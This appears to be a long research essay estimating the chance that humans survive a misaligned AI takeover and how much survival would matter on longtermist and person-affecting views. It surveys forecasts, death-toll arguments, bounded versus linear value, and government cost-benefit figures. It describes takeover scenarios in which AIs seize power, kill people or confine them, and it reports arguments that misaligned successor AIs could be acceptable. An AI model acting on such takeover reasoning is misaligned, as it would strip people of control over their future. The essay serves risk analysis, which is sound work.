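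Another objection to the 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough came from a commenter, who argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it even a small share of one's resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery money on apples. A billionth of what an AI could reach is about 20 galaxies, and an AI that likes humans a little may like 20 galaxies of something else much more. The commenter concluded that small motives fail by default and succeed only if the AI has some special feature, such as a taste for variety.

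Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a tiny share even after learning how much could be done with it. He thinks humans often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This answers the charge of fallacy but makes the 85% harder to defend, because many AIs that mildly prefer a world with humans would not meet this definition. If half of the AIs he counts as having a small motive were like the shopper, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would fall from 68% to 34%.

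Greenblatt bases his estimate of deaths during the takeover partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI may not. Greenblatt thinks mass killing might still be of little use to an AI that gains control gradually, because early on it would provoke a stronger response, and by the end the AI would already have won. One commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war, which would harm humans more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

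### Whether outcomes cluster at the extremes

Some people object that few likely outcomes are close to an average such as 50%. One commenter on Hutchinson's post found a death rate of around 35% implausible even in a very violent takeover, and expected either less than 5% or more than 95% of people to die.

Levin defends a similar view at greater length. He argues that people would fight an AI whose factories were boiling the oceans, and that either they would stop it early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also points out that the systems that protect people tend to fail suddenly. For example, hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are full, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Finally, he draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

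The argument about resistance is strongest for an AI that people could still threaten. An AI that had secured its position could move people into shelters whether they fought or not. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because a crash strikes everyone in one place at once, whereas people live all over the planet. Plagues and wars have often killed an intermediate share of a population. Greenblatt also questioned the clustering, asking whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. If it would not, an AI might stop somewhere in between.

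Levin's own numbers need some care. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These can't be probabilities given a takeover. If they were, and the middle group lost half its people on average, expected deaths would be about 33%, far below the 89% he states. The 89% makes sense only if nearly all of the 63% consists of futures without a takeover. Takeovers then have a total probability of 37%, and expected deaths given a takeover are

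(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89

This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody, which MacAskill considers quite likely. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 33/47, or about 70%. On this calculation, Levin's two clusters mostly separate futures in which AI takes over from futures in which it doesn't. By his figures, about 78% of the takeovers end at or near extinction.

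Greenblatt's average could still be right if outcomes were clustered, since half of takeovers could kill nearly everyone and half nearly no one. But his 25% estimate for extinction might then be too low. If half of takeovers killed more than 99% of people and, as he guessed in 2023, two thirds of those killed everyone, the chance of extinction after a takeover would be 33%. If the cluster were at 95% deaths instead, 400 million people would remain, so those takeovers would not count as extinction.

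### Polls and surveys

Larger groups have answered questions about AI catastrophe, but usually not about whether humans would survive a takeover. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

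Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey for overstating the danger. The responses also cannot show what researchers think about survival, because the survey's wording combines takeovers that kill everyone with takeovers that people survive. A researcher who is sure that a takeover would kill everyone and one who is sure it would kill no one should give the same answer if they agree on how likely a takeover is.

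A newer edition of the survey may not help unless the wording changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey was repeated in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. University College London asked 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks, but this doesn't show how likely the researchers thought those risks were.

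The organizers of a February 2026 meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety also combined the two outcomes. Among 59 attendees, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

Lists of public figures' "p(doom)", their probability of an AI disaster, have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46% and warns that definitions of doom vary. His 46% was the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It included 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction from other causes and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. The chance that most people die because of a takeover was less than a quarter of the 46%.

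The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, hosted polls in December 2025 that did separate mass loss of life from disempowerment. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, respondents first chose the mildest event they would call doom, on a scale from mass suffering to greater inequality. About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. Others estimated the probability of each outcome following artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. The median estimates were 15% for mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without it.

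The two medians are weak evidence that a takeover has an even chance of being deadly, because only 12 people answered the question about mass deaths, some of those deaths might not involve a takeover, and the medians need not describe any one person's view. One respondent gave 15% for mass deaths and 60% for disempowerment without them, and so thought a takeover without mass deaths was at least four times as likely as one with them. Another thought the intermediate scenarios were unstable and that people without power who got in the way would die.

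The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). They estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow.

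A takeover that killed fewer than 10% of people would not count as a catastrophe in these forecasts, whereas a human attack that used AI might. Estimating the chance of survival from them therefore requires a separate estimate of how likely a takeover is. Someone who accepted both the experts' 10% for catastrophe and Christiano's 22% for takeover would have to think that more than half of takeovers spare at least nine people in ten, at least for the first few years. But experts who think catastrophe is so unlikely may also think takeover is much less likely than Christiano does. Experts and superforecasters disagree widely even about extinction. In the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle 90% of nonzero estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

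In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to avoid relying on intuition by collecting types of past events that an AI takeover or extinction might resemble. The resulting estimate of the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the estimated chance of human extinction, which suggests that many AIs could gain power without killing everyone. But expected control includes futures in which AIs hold only part of the power, so dividing the chance of extinction by expected control would not give the chance of extinction after a complete takeover. The choice of comparable events is also subjective, and Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough.

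### How much weight the estimates can bear

Christiano and Greenblatt both put deaths at about one half, but their estimates were not independent. Greenblatt posted his 2023 estimate under the same article as Christiano's comments. Levin wrote in response to Greenblatt, and MacAskill recommended Greenblatt's notes as probably the best work on expected deaths. A reader who replied to Christiano's 2023 figures with his own also thought that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers. He suspected that the similarity between their numbers mostly showed how little information such numbers contain.

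The people who made these estimates claim little precision for them. Christiano said his figures had about half a significant digit and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Greenblatt called his 2025 notes "pretty low effort" and regretted that LessWrong's editors featured them. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, and skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to predicting the motives of a new kind of mind.

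Greenblatt's calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts most of his figures but doubts that an AI would have any motive to spare people should expect extinction. Someone who mainly fears a violent takeover should expect many deaths but a much smaller chance of extinction. The evidence on kindness and trade is too uncertain to justify either Soares and Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction or the assumption that survival is assured.

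A range of 20% to 80% seems reasonable for q, the probability that humans go extinct after a takeover. Lowering q from 80% to 20% reduces the expected loss from a takeover by 0.6 × (v_s − v_e), where v_s is the value of the future if humans survive the takeover and v_e is its value if they don't. If human survival would preserve a tenth of the future's value, the reduction is 6% of the future's value.

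## How much of the future's value human survival would save

Many longtermists think human survival after an AI takeover would preserve far less than a tenth of the future's value, because the AI would get the stars and humans would get one planet at most. Whether they are right depends on how value grows with resources and on what the AI would do with its share.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if an advanced civilization settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Minds running on computers would be more numerous still. The machinery around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run

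10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at a time. Every century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible lives. Even if all the people were biological, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean this loss from delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, later writers mostly use it for the loss if expansion into space fails or goes badly. The usage changed because of Bostrom's own argument that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first. He reasoned that since galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the chance of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years (1% of a billion).

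A person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept this. The argument mainly requires that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks it is enough if a significant part of what is good works this way. The first condition leads to linear value, the assumption that twice the resources, well used, give twice the value, without limit.

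The supercluster is a small part of the cosmic endowment. MacAskill and Assadi estimate in *Beyond Existential Risk* that about 10²² star systems are within reach, a billion times as many as Bostrom counted.

### Why a reserve for humans would count as a catastrophe

MacAskill and Assadi count it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI conserves humans the way people conserve giant pandas. Pandas have protected forests and keepers who want them to breed, but they have no influence over the rest of the world and will never have more land than people choose to give them. Humans left with one star system out of 10²² would be in the same position. They might be happy there for billions of years, but it would still be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because they would have permanently lost the chance to do far more.

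Greenblatt agrees in his notes for Redwood Research that even a takeover without extinction would probably make the future much less good, because the cosmic endowment would be put to much worse uses.

It wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself for humans to get only a small share of space. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes deliberately dividing space in a similar way. Humans would govern the region around Earth, while AIs that had passed long testing and reflected carefully on ethics would use distant space to create as much value as possible. This proposal differs from the panda future in what the AIs would do with all the other stars.

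### Three worked cases

The expected loss from a takeover is

L = 1 − [q v_e + (1 − q) v_s]

where q is again the chance of extinction, and v_s and v_e are the shares of the future's value that remain with and without human survivors. Suppose new evidence lowered q from 0.9 to 0.1. The evidence on kindness and trade could not justify such a large change, so the example is generous to the view that survival matters.

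| Assumption | v_s | v_e | L when q = 0.9 | L when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, and the AI wastes what it takes | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 − (9 × 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Bounded value, and the AI's own civilization is worthless | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| The AI's own civilization is worth half as much as a human future | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Human survival reduces the loss by less than a billionth if value is linear, and by more than two fifths if value is bounded, meaning that total value has a ceiling. If the AI's civilization is valuable in its own right, the loss is the same whether people live or die. Someone who believed this would have a strong reason to care which AI took over, but no reason to care whether it spared people for the sake of the long-run future.

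### If value grows with resources

A billionth of the cosmic endowment is a very generous estimate of what survivors would keep. That is 10¹³ star systems, as many as Bostrom counted in the whole supercluster, whereas one solar system is only 10⁻²² of the endowment. One percent would be about 200 million galaxies, and an AI would need to be much more than slightly kind to leave humans that much.

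Greenblatt reasons similarly. He thinks people should be able to live as long as they want, but even in his ideal future he expects most resources to go to something better than keeping biological humans alive, such as minds with far richer experiences. He thinks a trillionth of resources would be enough for the humans, though he is sympathetic to giving them as much as a thousandth. He has therefore said that extinction would not make a full AI takeover much worse.

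In absolute terms, the survivors would still matter enormously. A population of ten billion, with each person living 100 years, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. Someone with linear values should be very glad to save them, but has to compare this with what else the same effort could achieve. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 would do no more good than reducing the probability of a takeover by one part in 1.25 billion of its current value.

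The survivors' world would not necessarily be bleak just because its share of the total value is tiny. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow. Even today's world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

The conclusion depends on what humans would do if no takeover happened. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which nobody deliberately aims at what is good would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. Together these guesses put a future without that aim below 1% of the best. But if people would use many stars badly, they would probably use one star badly too, and the ratio between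 the value of the survivors' future and that of a free humanity would stay about the same. Even if the survivors used their star perfectly and a free humanity reached only 1% of what was possible, v_s would rise from 10⁻²² to 10⁻²⁰.

The exception is the case where humanity would never have settled other star systems anyway. An AI that left people the solar system would then take away much less, and survival could preserve most of the value even on a linear view. Someone who doubts that large-scale space settlement will happen therefore has more reason to be reassured by survival than someone who expects it.

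### If a modest future is close to the best

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a simple form of bounded value. Add up everyone's wellbeing, then convert the total into value using a curve that keeps rising but levels off below a maximum. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such curve. Suppose that a total of 1 stands for 100 billion very happy people at any time, for as long as civilization lasts. Then

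tanh(1) ≈ 0.76

and the maximum is 1, so no future could be more than about 31% better, however many galaxies it filled. A population of 55 billion, equally happy and lasting equally long, would score 0.5. Ten billion would score only 0.1. On this scale, a reserve worth 0.5 would need about seven times as many people as are alive today. Earth's sunlight could easily supply the energy for them.

This result depends on the choice of scale. The scale's ceiling has to be low enough for a modest future to come near it. But if humanity has nearly reached the ceiling already, there is little value left for a takeover to destroy.

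MacAskill and Assadi make bounded value attractive with an example they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere. They can join any of many different cultures and do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. Science advances without endangering the world, and people settle conflicts by bargaining. Nature has recovered on Earth, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would probably say that this future is at least a large fraction as good as the best possible one.

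A gamble can show how strong this intuition is. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines one future as twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction within a few hundred years is exactly as good as a guarantee of the lesser future. Someone who thinks v_s is 0.5 should therefore consider a guaranteed reserve exactly as good as a coin toss between extinction and the free future that humanity could expect without a takeover.

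MacAskill and Assadi report a much weaker intuition. They wouldn't give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the best future. If a reserve were worth a thousandth, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 would reduce the loss by 0.0008, not 0.4.

### Whether a powerless humanity could live in a utopia

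*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could still flourish once an AI's position was secure, within the limits of the resources it had set aside for them. The superintelligent systems protecting them would use only a fraction of those resources and leave the rest for people to use. This assumes that the AI cares enough about humans not to let them die out, perhaps as people would hesitate to let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses disappear.

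An AI like that could give people health, safety, wealth and a great deal of personal freedom. Other parts of common-sense utopia are less certain. An AI guarding against a rival superintelligence would have a reason to restrict research and stop people from leaving the solar system. Nature would recover only if the AI preserved Earth instead of moving people into shelters. Whether digital minds suffered would depend on how the AI behaved everywhere else.

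The description of common-sense utopia also leaves out who governs. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go might consider a good reserve nearly perfect, but someone who thinks humanity should decide its own future would value it less, even if the AI never interfered in anyone's daily life.

Any estimate of v_s has to average over good and bad reserves. If survivors had a 30% chance of a life worth 0.9 and a 70% chance of something like a zoo, worth 0.1, v_s would be 0.34. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 would then reduce the loss by 0.27, which is still a lot.

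The average may be lower than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest treating the future's value as the product of many factors, so that one serious failure can ruin a future that does well in other respects. Five factors at 0.8 each give a product of 0.33, but if one falls to 0.1, the product drops to 0.04. They argue that most plausible moral views, including those on which value is bounded, are hard to satisfy in this way.

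### Problems with a ceiling on value

Accepting a ceiling on value may not be enough to get the result in the table. If the ceiling applies to all the wellbeing in the universe, happy aliens elsewhere count towards it. MacAskill and Assadi observe that when the existing total is very large, anything people on Earth do changes it only slightly, and a small stretch of a curve is almost a straight line. Compared with the whole cosmic endowment, a reserve would then be worth about as little as it is on a linear view. A person could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to what civilization from Earth adds. But then the AI's own civilization would presumably count too, and if its minds were happy, they might come close to the ceiling without any humans.

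Suffering is a bigger problem. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has a limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even though a wonderful society may not seem ten times as good when it is ten times as large. If one happy solar system is close to the best possible future, while suffering adds up across 10²² star systems, the worst future is over 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. On this view, whether the AI would fill space with suffering matters much more than whether it would leave people alive, and even a very small change in the chance of vast suffering could outweigh all the value a reserve would save.

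### Whether misaligned AIs might use the stars well

The linear case in the table assumes that the AI creates nothing of value. Christiano questioned this in a 2018 essay about which misaligned AIs people should be happy to see flourish. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor is worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI.

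Christiano argued, while stressing how uncertain he was, that at least some misaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. In his example, people simulate Earth, rerunning evolution until it produces a civilization, and then give that civilization control. If every civilization did this, and checked that the one it chose would do the same, each would in effect swap places with another much like itself. He thought this would be better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But companies don't build AI this way, and Christiano warned against assuming that AIs will resemble children who grow up and make their own kind of art. They might be more like an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe pursuing something like profit.

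Christiano also distinguished between an AI whose experiences matter morally and an AI that wants good things to happen. People should avoid mistreating a conscious AI, but that doesn't mean they should be happy with whatever it does. He thought an AI's preferences would have far more influence on the long-run future than its own experiences.

He tentatively guessed that a misaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the value that building it would otherwise lose, though he could imagine revising this to 0% or to more than 90%. Even if people knew how to build a misaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, he still wanted them to build aligned AI, because it would give them more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

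Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the EA Forum, is more sympathetic to misaligned AIs. He argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that favouring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. People are happy to give their children some control over the future even though the children won't share all their values, and he would do the same for AIs.

In 2024 Barnett gave a fuller argument about total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing. He thinks advanced AIs will probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may not be rare. Even an AI whose goal was to make paperclips might feel satisfaction when it achieved it. AIs also learn from human writing, so their ideas of what is valuable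 might not be very alien. And most humans aren't utilitarians, since they prefer small families to large populations and would rather preserve wild land than use it to support as many happy minds as possible. He concluded that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI might be about neutral.

### Value by accident and value on purpose

Greenblatt replied that this leaves out the main source of value. He expects nearly all of it to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, and very little as a side effect of economic activity. Only a minority of humans may want to use distant galaxies for the good of others, but that minority might be able to get most of those galaxies. If 90% of people mainly wanted status and spent their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the other 10% could buy enormous computing power cheaply. He also expects thoughtful humans to be more likely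 than AIs to agree with him after long reflection.

Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether people create it for themselves or for others. This is true on a utilitarian view, but it doesn't determine how much happiness there would be. Greenblatt thought that selfish beings would create far fewer minds than altruists would. Even if two groups both tried to create good experiences, they might disagree so much about which experiences were best that, by one group's standards, the other's efforts would be worth only a hundredth as much as its own.

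Their disagreement depends partly on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones, which *Beyond Existential Risk* examines. In a survey in which people compared their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the first at least twice as intense as the second. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of bliss during his epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. If the differences are this large, an AI civilization that was merely content would be worth very little compared with one that aimed for the best experiences. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only slowly as the stimulus grows, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works the same way. MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism about how much better the best uses are.

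Another participant in the discussion with Barnett gave a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. An AI aligned with all of humanity would give your values a weight of one in 1,000. An AI with random values would give them, on average, a weight of one in a million. The AI aligned with humanity is therefore much better for you, even if most people disagree with you.

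Barnett objected that the same reasoning should make people fear their own descendants, because utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and future generations might abandon it. The other participant replied that people today have more in common with future humans than with AIs, including pleasure, pain and empathy, and that these traits may help explain why anyone becomes a utilitarian. Barnett thought a wish to create many good experiences was simple enough for other minds to arrive at independently.

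### The numbers on each side

Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed less in their numerical estimates than in their arguments. Greenblatt thought that AIs that took over would achieve perhaps 10% to 30% of the value of a future under human control. He estimated 50% to 90% for aliens, because he expects the kind of AI that takes over to come out of training with stranger and narrower values than aliens have. Barnett asked why aliens' values should be closer to human values than those of AIs that learn from human data.

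Barnett rated aligned AI built immediately at 100% and misaligned AI built immediately at 15%. If people waited a century to build it, he rated aligned AI at 50% and misaligned AI at 25%. By his figures, misaligned AI would achieve about a seventh of the value of aligned AI if built now, and half if built in a century, which is the share in the last row of the table. He said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. They also reflect his concern for people alive today, most of whom would be dead in 100 years, so they don't measure only what the AIs would do with the stars.

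These estimates support the last row in one respect. If an AI civilization is worth 10% to 30% of a human future, a takeover loses 70% to 90% of the value, and on a linear view the survival of people on one planet barely reduces that loss. But none of the three thinks the AI's values can be taken for granted. The value of an AI civilization could also be negative. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build vast numbers of worker minds that felt pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them.

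Survival and a good future might also be correlated because both depend on the AI's values. Suppose half of the AIs that could take over have absorbed some human values, and they spare people and create a future worth 0.4. The other half kill everyone and create nothing. Then q is 0.5, v_s is 0.4, v_e is 0, and the loss is 0.8. The first kind of future is better because of how the AI uses the stars, so survival alone would not preserve 0.4 of the value. If aliens traded with the second kind of AI to keep people on a reserve, q would fall to zero, but on a linear view the loss would still be about 0.8.

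So it matters why people would survive. Evidence that AIs tend to absorb human values is reason to expect a better future overall, while evidence that sparing people takes few resources, or that someone would compensate the AI for doing so, is mainly reason to expect that people would survive.

### Uncertainty between moral views

Few people are certain that value is linear or that it is bounded. Suppose a longtermist gives bounded value a credence of 10% and linear value 90%, and uses the figures in the table for each. When q is 0.9, the expected loss is

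(0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.995

and when q is 0.1, it is

(0.1 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.955

With this credence in bounded value, the improvement is worth as much as a relative reduction of about 4% in the probability of a takeover. With certainty in linear value, it was worth a relative reduction of less than a billionth. With a credence of 1% in bounded value, it would be worth about 0.4%, and with 50%, about 21%.

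This calculation assumes that a future without a takeover is worth the same amount on both views. MacAskill and Assadi discuss several ways to compare moral theories, but philosophers disagree about which is right, and even about whether such comparisons make sense. One alternative is to assume that some ordinary outcome has the same value on both views. Suppose that outcome is the reserve, and that it is worth one unit. A future without a takeover is then worth two units if value is bounded and a billion if it is linear. At a credence of 10% in bounded value, nearly all the expected value comes from the linear view, and survival again makes up only about a billionth of what is at stake.

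But a person who compares theories in this way may end up giving more and more influence to increasingly extreme theories. A theory on which the best futures are a hundred times better still would have even more influence, unless the person thought it at least a hundred times less likely, and the same would be true of the next theory. MacAskill and Assadi think that methods like this give too much weight to theories with extreme upsides. A longtermist who agrees, and who has even a modest credence in bounded value, should count human survival as a real though limited part of what a takeover puts at risk.

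## What survival changes for those who care most about people alive today

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will care whether those people die and how the rest of their lives go, but hardly at all about how many star systems an AI takes. Evidence that an AI would spare people alive today therefore lowers the priority of preventing a takeover far more for this person than for most longtermists. If only deaths count, a takeover that killed 5% of people would be one eighteenth as bad as one that killed 90%, but the gap shrinks quickly once how the survivors' lives go counts too.

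### Two ways of counting mostly the living

Person-affecting moral views count benefits and harms to people who exist anyway, but not the creation of new people. On these views, human extinction is terrible because about 8.2 billion people would die, and the absence of later generations is no further loss. An AI that killed 99% of people would therefore do 99% as much harm as one that killed everyone. So someone who holds such a view should judge AI risk by the share of people who would die rather than by q, the chance of extinction.

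Greenblatt finds pure person-affecting views very implausible, because they imply indifference to the torture of any number of people who don't exist yet. A view that counted future suffering but not future happiness would avoid this, though he thinks it might end up focused mostly on preventing suffering in the very long run. He also suspects that many people who call their views person-affecting really mean that they care about existing people with diminishing returns. Otherwise they should want to use the galaxies to run enormous numbers of happy copies of people alive today, which almost nobody wants.

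Government cost-benefit analysis reaches a similar result by a different method. Economists find out how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, either by asking them or by observing, for example, how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the "value of a statistical life" is $7 million.

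This method can count people born before a disaster strikes, but they make up a small part of the total. Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025.

### Expected deaths

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover over the next century is 10%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

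0.1 × 8.2 billion × (share of people the takeover kills)

This comes to about 740 million if a takeover kills 90% of people, 410 million if it kills half, and 41 million if it kills 5%.

Nuclear war is a useful comparison. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century, and researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average. Multiplying the two gives 275 million expected deaths. The expected deaths from AI takeover are higher if it kills 90% or half of humanity, but only about a seventh as high if it kills 5%. The two risks are equal if a takeover kills about a third of people.

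The nuclear figure may be too high. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of war closer to 3%, which would lower the point of equality to about a fifth. Shulman also expects fewer deaths than Rodriguez does, though still billions. Engineered pandemics are harder to compare. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth before 2100. That implies at least 62 million expected deaths, which is also more than the expected deaths from a takeover that would kill 5% of people.

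All these figures cover a century, and most people alive today will die of other causes before it ends. A takeover in 2035 would threaten nearly everyone alive today, while a nuclear war in 2110 would threaten very few of them. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore give AI more weight in this comparison than it would get from the totals alone.

### What a government should pay

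Shulman and Thornley consider a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion of 9 billion people. Lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to lower the chance by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion.

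The same method works for a takeover. The table shows how much the United States, with about 330 million people, would gain from lowering the chance of a takeover this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The last column uses the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%.

| Share of people a takeover kills | American lives saved on average | Value on cautious assumptions | Value on standard assumptions |
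|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 297,000 | $1.06 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 50% | 165,000 | $590 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 5% | 16,500 | $59 billion | $145 billion |

The amount worth paying falls by a factor of 18 from the first row to the last, but even $59 billion is far more than Shulman and Thornley's budget for AI safety and governance, which is at most $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious assumptions, that budget would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a takeover by one in 106,000 when a takeover kills 90% of people, or by one in 6,000 when it kills 5%. Good odds of survival mean the spending must reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile, but that reduction may still be easy to achieve.

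The economist Charles Jones comes to a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He observes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in lost economic activity to counter a danger that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. A 10% chance of a takeover that kills 5% of people gives each person a larger risk of death, 0.5%. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations.

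High odds of survival weaken one of Shulman and Thornley's broader claims. They argue that voters would reject the extreme sacrifices that longtermism could require, but would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy. This argument works well for disasters that kill billions. If a takeover would kill few people, cost-benefit analysis gives much less reason to prevent it, while a longtermist who thinks value grows in proportion to resources sees almost the same loss as before. A government that counted only deaths might stop spending on prevention well before such a longtermist wanted it to.

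Ord thinks ordinary concern extends further than this. He argues that many moral views must regard it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, for reasons that can come from the past as well as the future. For instance, someone might feel that people today owe it to their ancestors to carry on what those ancestors began. But this is mainly a reason to prevent extinction, so it too would give less reason to prioritize AI risk if people were likely to survive.

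### What a count of deaths leaves out

Let d be the share of living people that a takeover kills, and let w be how good the survivors' remaining lives are, as a share of how good they would have been without a takeover. For people alive today, the loss is

1 − (1 − d) w

If w is 1, the survivors lose nothing and the formula reduces to d, the share of people killed. But an AI takeover would permanently take away people's power to govern themselves. The value of a statistical life does not include this loss, because economists derive it only from risks of death. Suppose people considered life without self-government 10% worse, so that w is 0.9. A takeover that kills 5% of people then has a loss of 0.145 rather than 0.05, and one that kills 90% has a loss of 0.91, which makes the deadlier takeover about six times as bad rather than 18 times.

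If survivors lived in cramped shelters or under constant surveillance, and their lives were half as good as they would have been, survival would prevent less than half of the harm of extinction even if 95% of people survived. The loss would be 0.525, where extinction is 1. If only 10% survived, it would be 0.95.

Survival can even make a takeover worse. If an AI kept people in conditions as bad as their lives would otherwise have been good, w would be −1. The loss would then be 1.1 if 90% of people died and 1.95 if only 5% died, because more people would be left to suffer. This outcome may be unlikely, but even a small chance of it matters. If survivors had a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of this outcome, the average value of w would be 0.8, and the expected loss from a takeover that killed 5% of people would be almost five times the loss from the deaths alone.

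Some people's concern about AI risk would depend little on the exact probability of mass death. Christiano wrote in 2023 that the probability of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and that the exact figure wasn't a big factor in how much he cared about AI risk.

### What delay would take from people alive today

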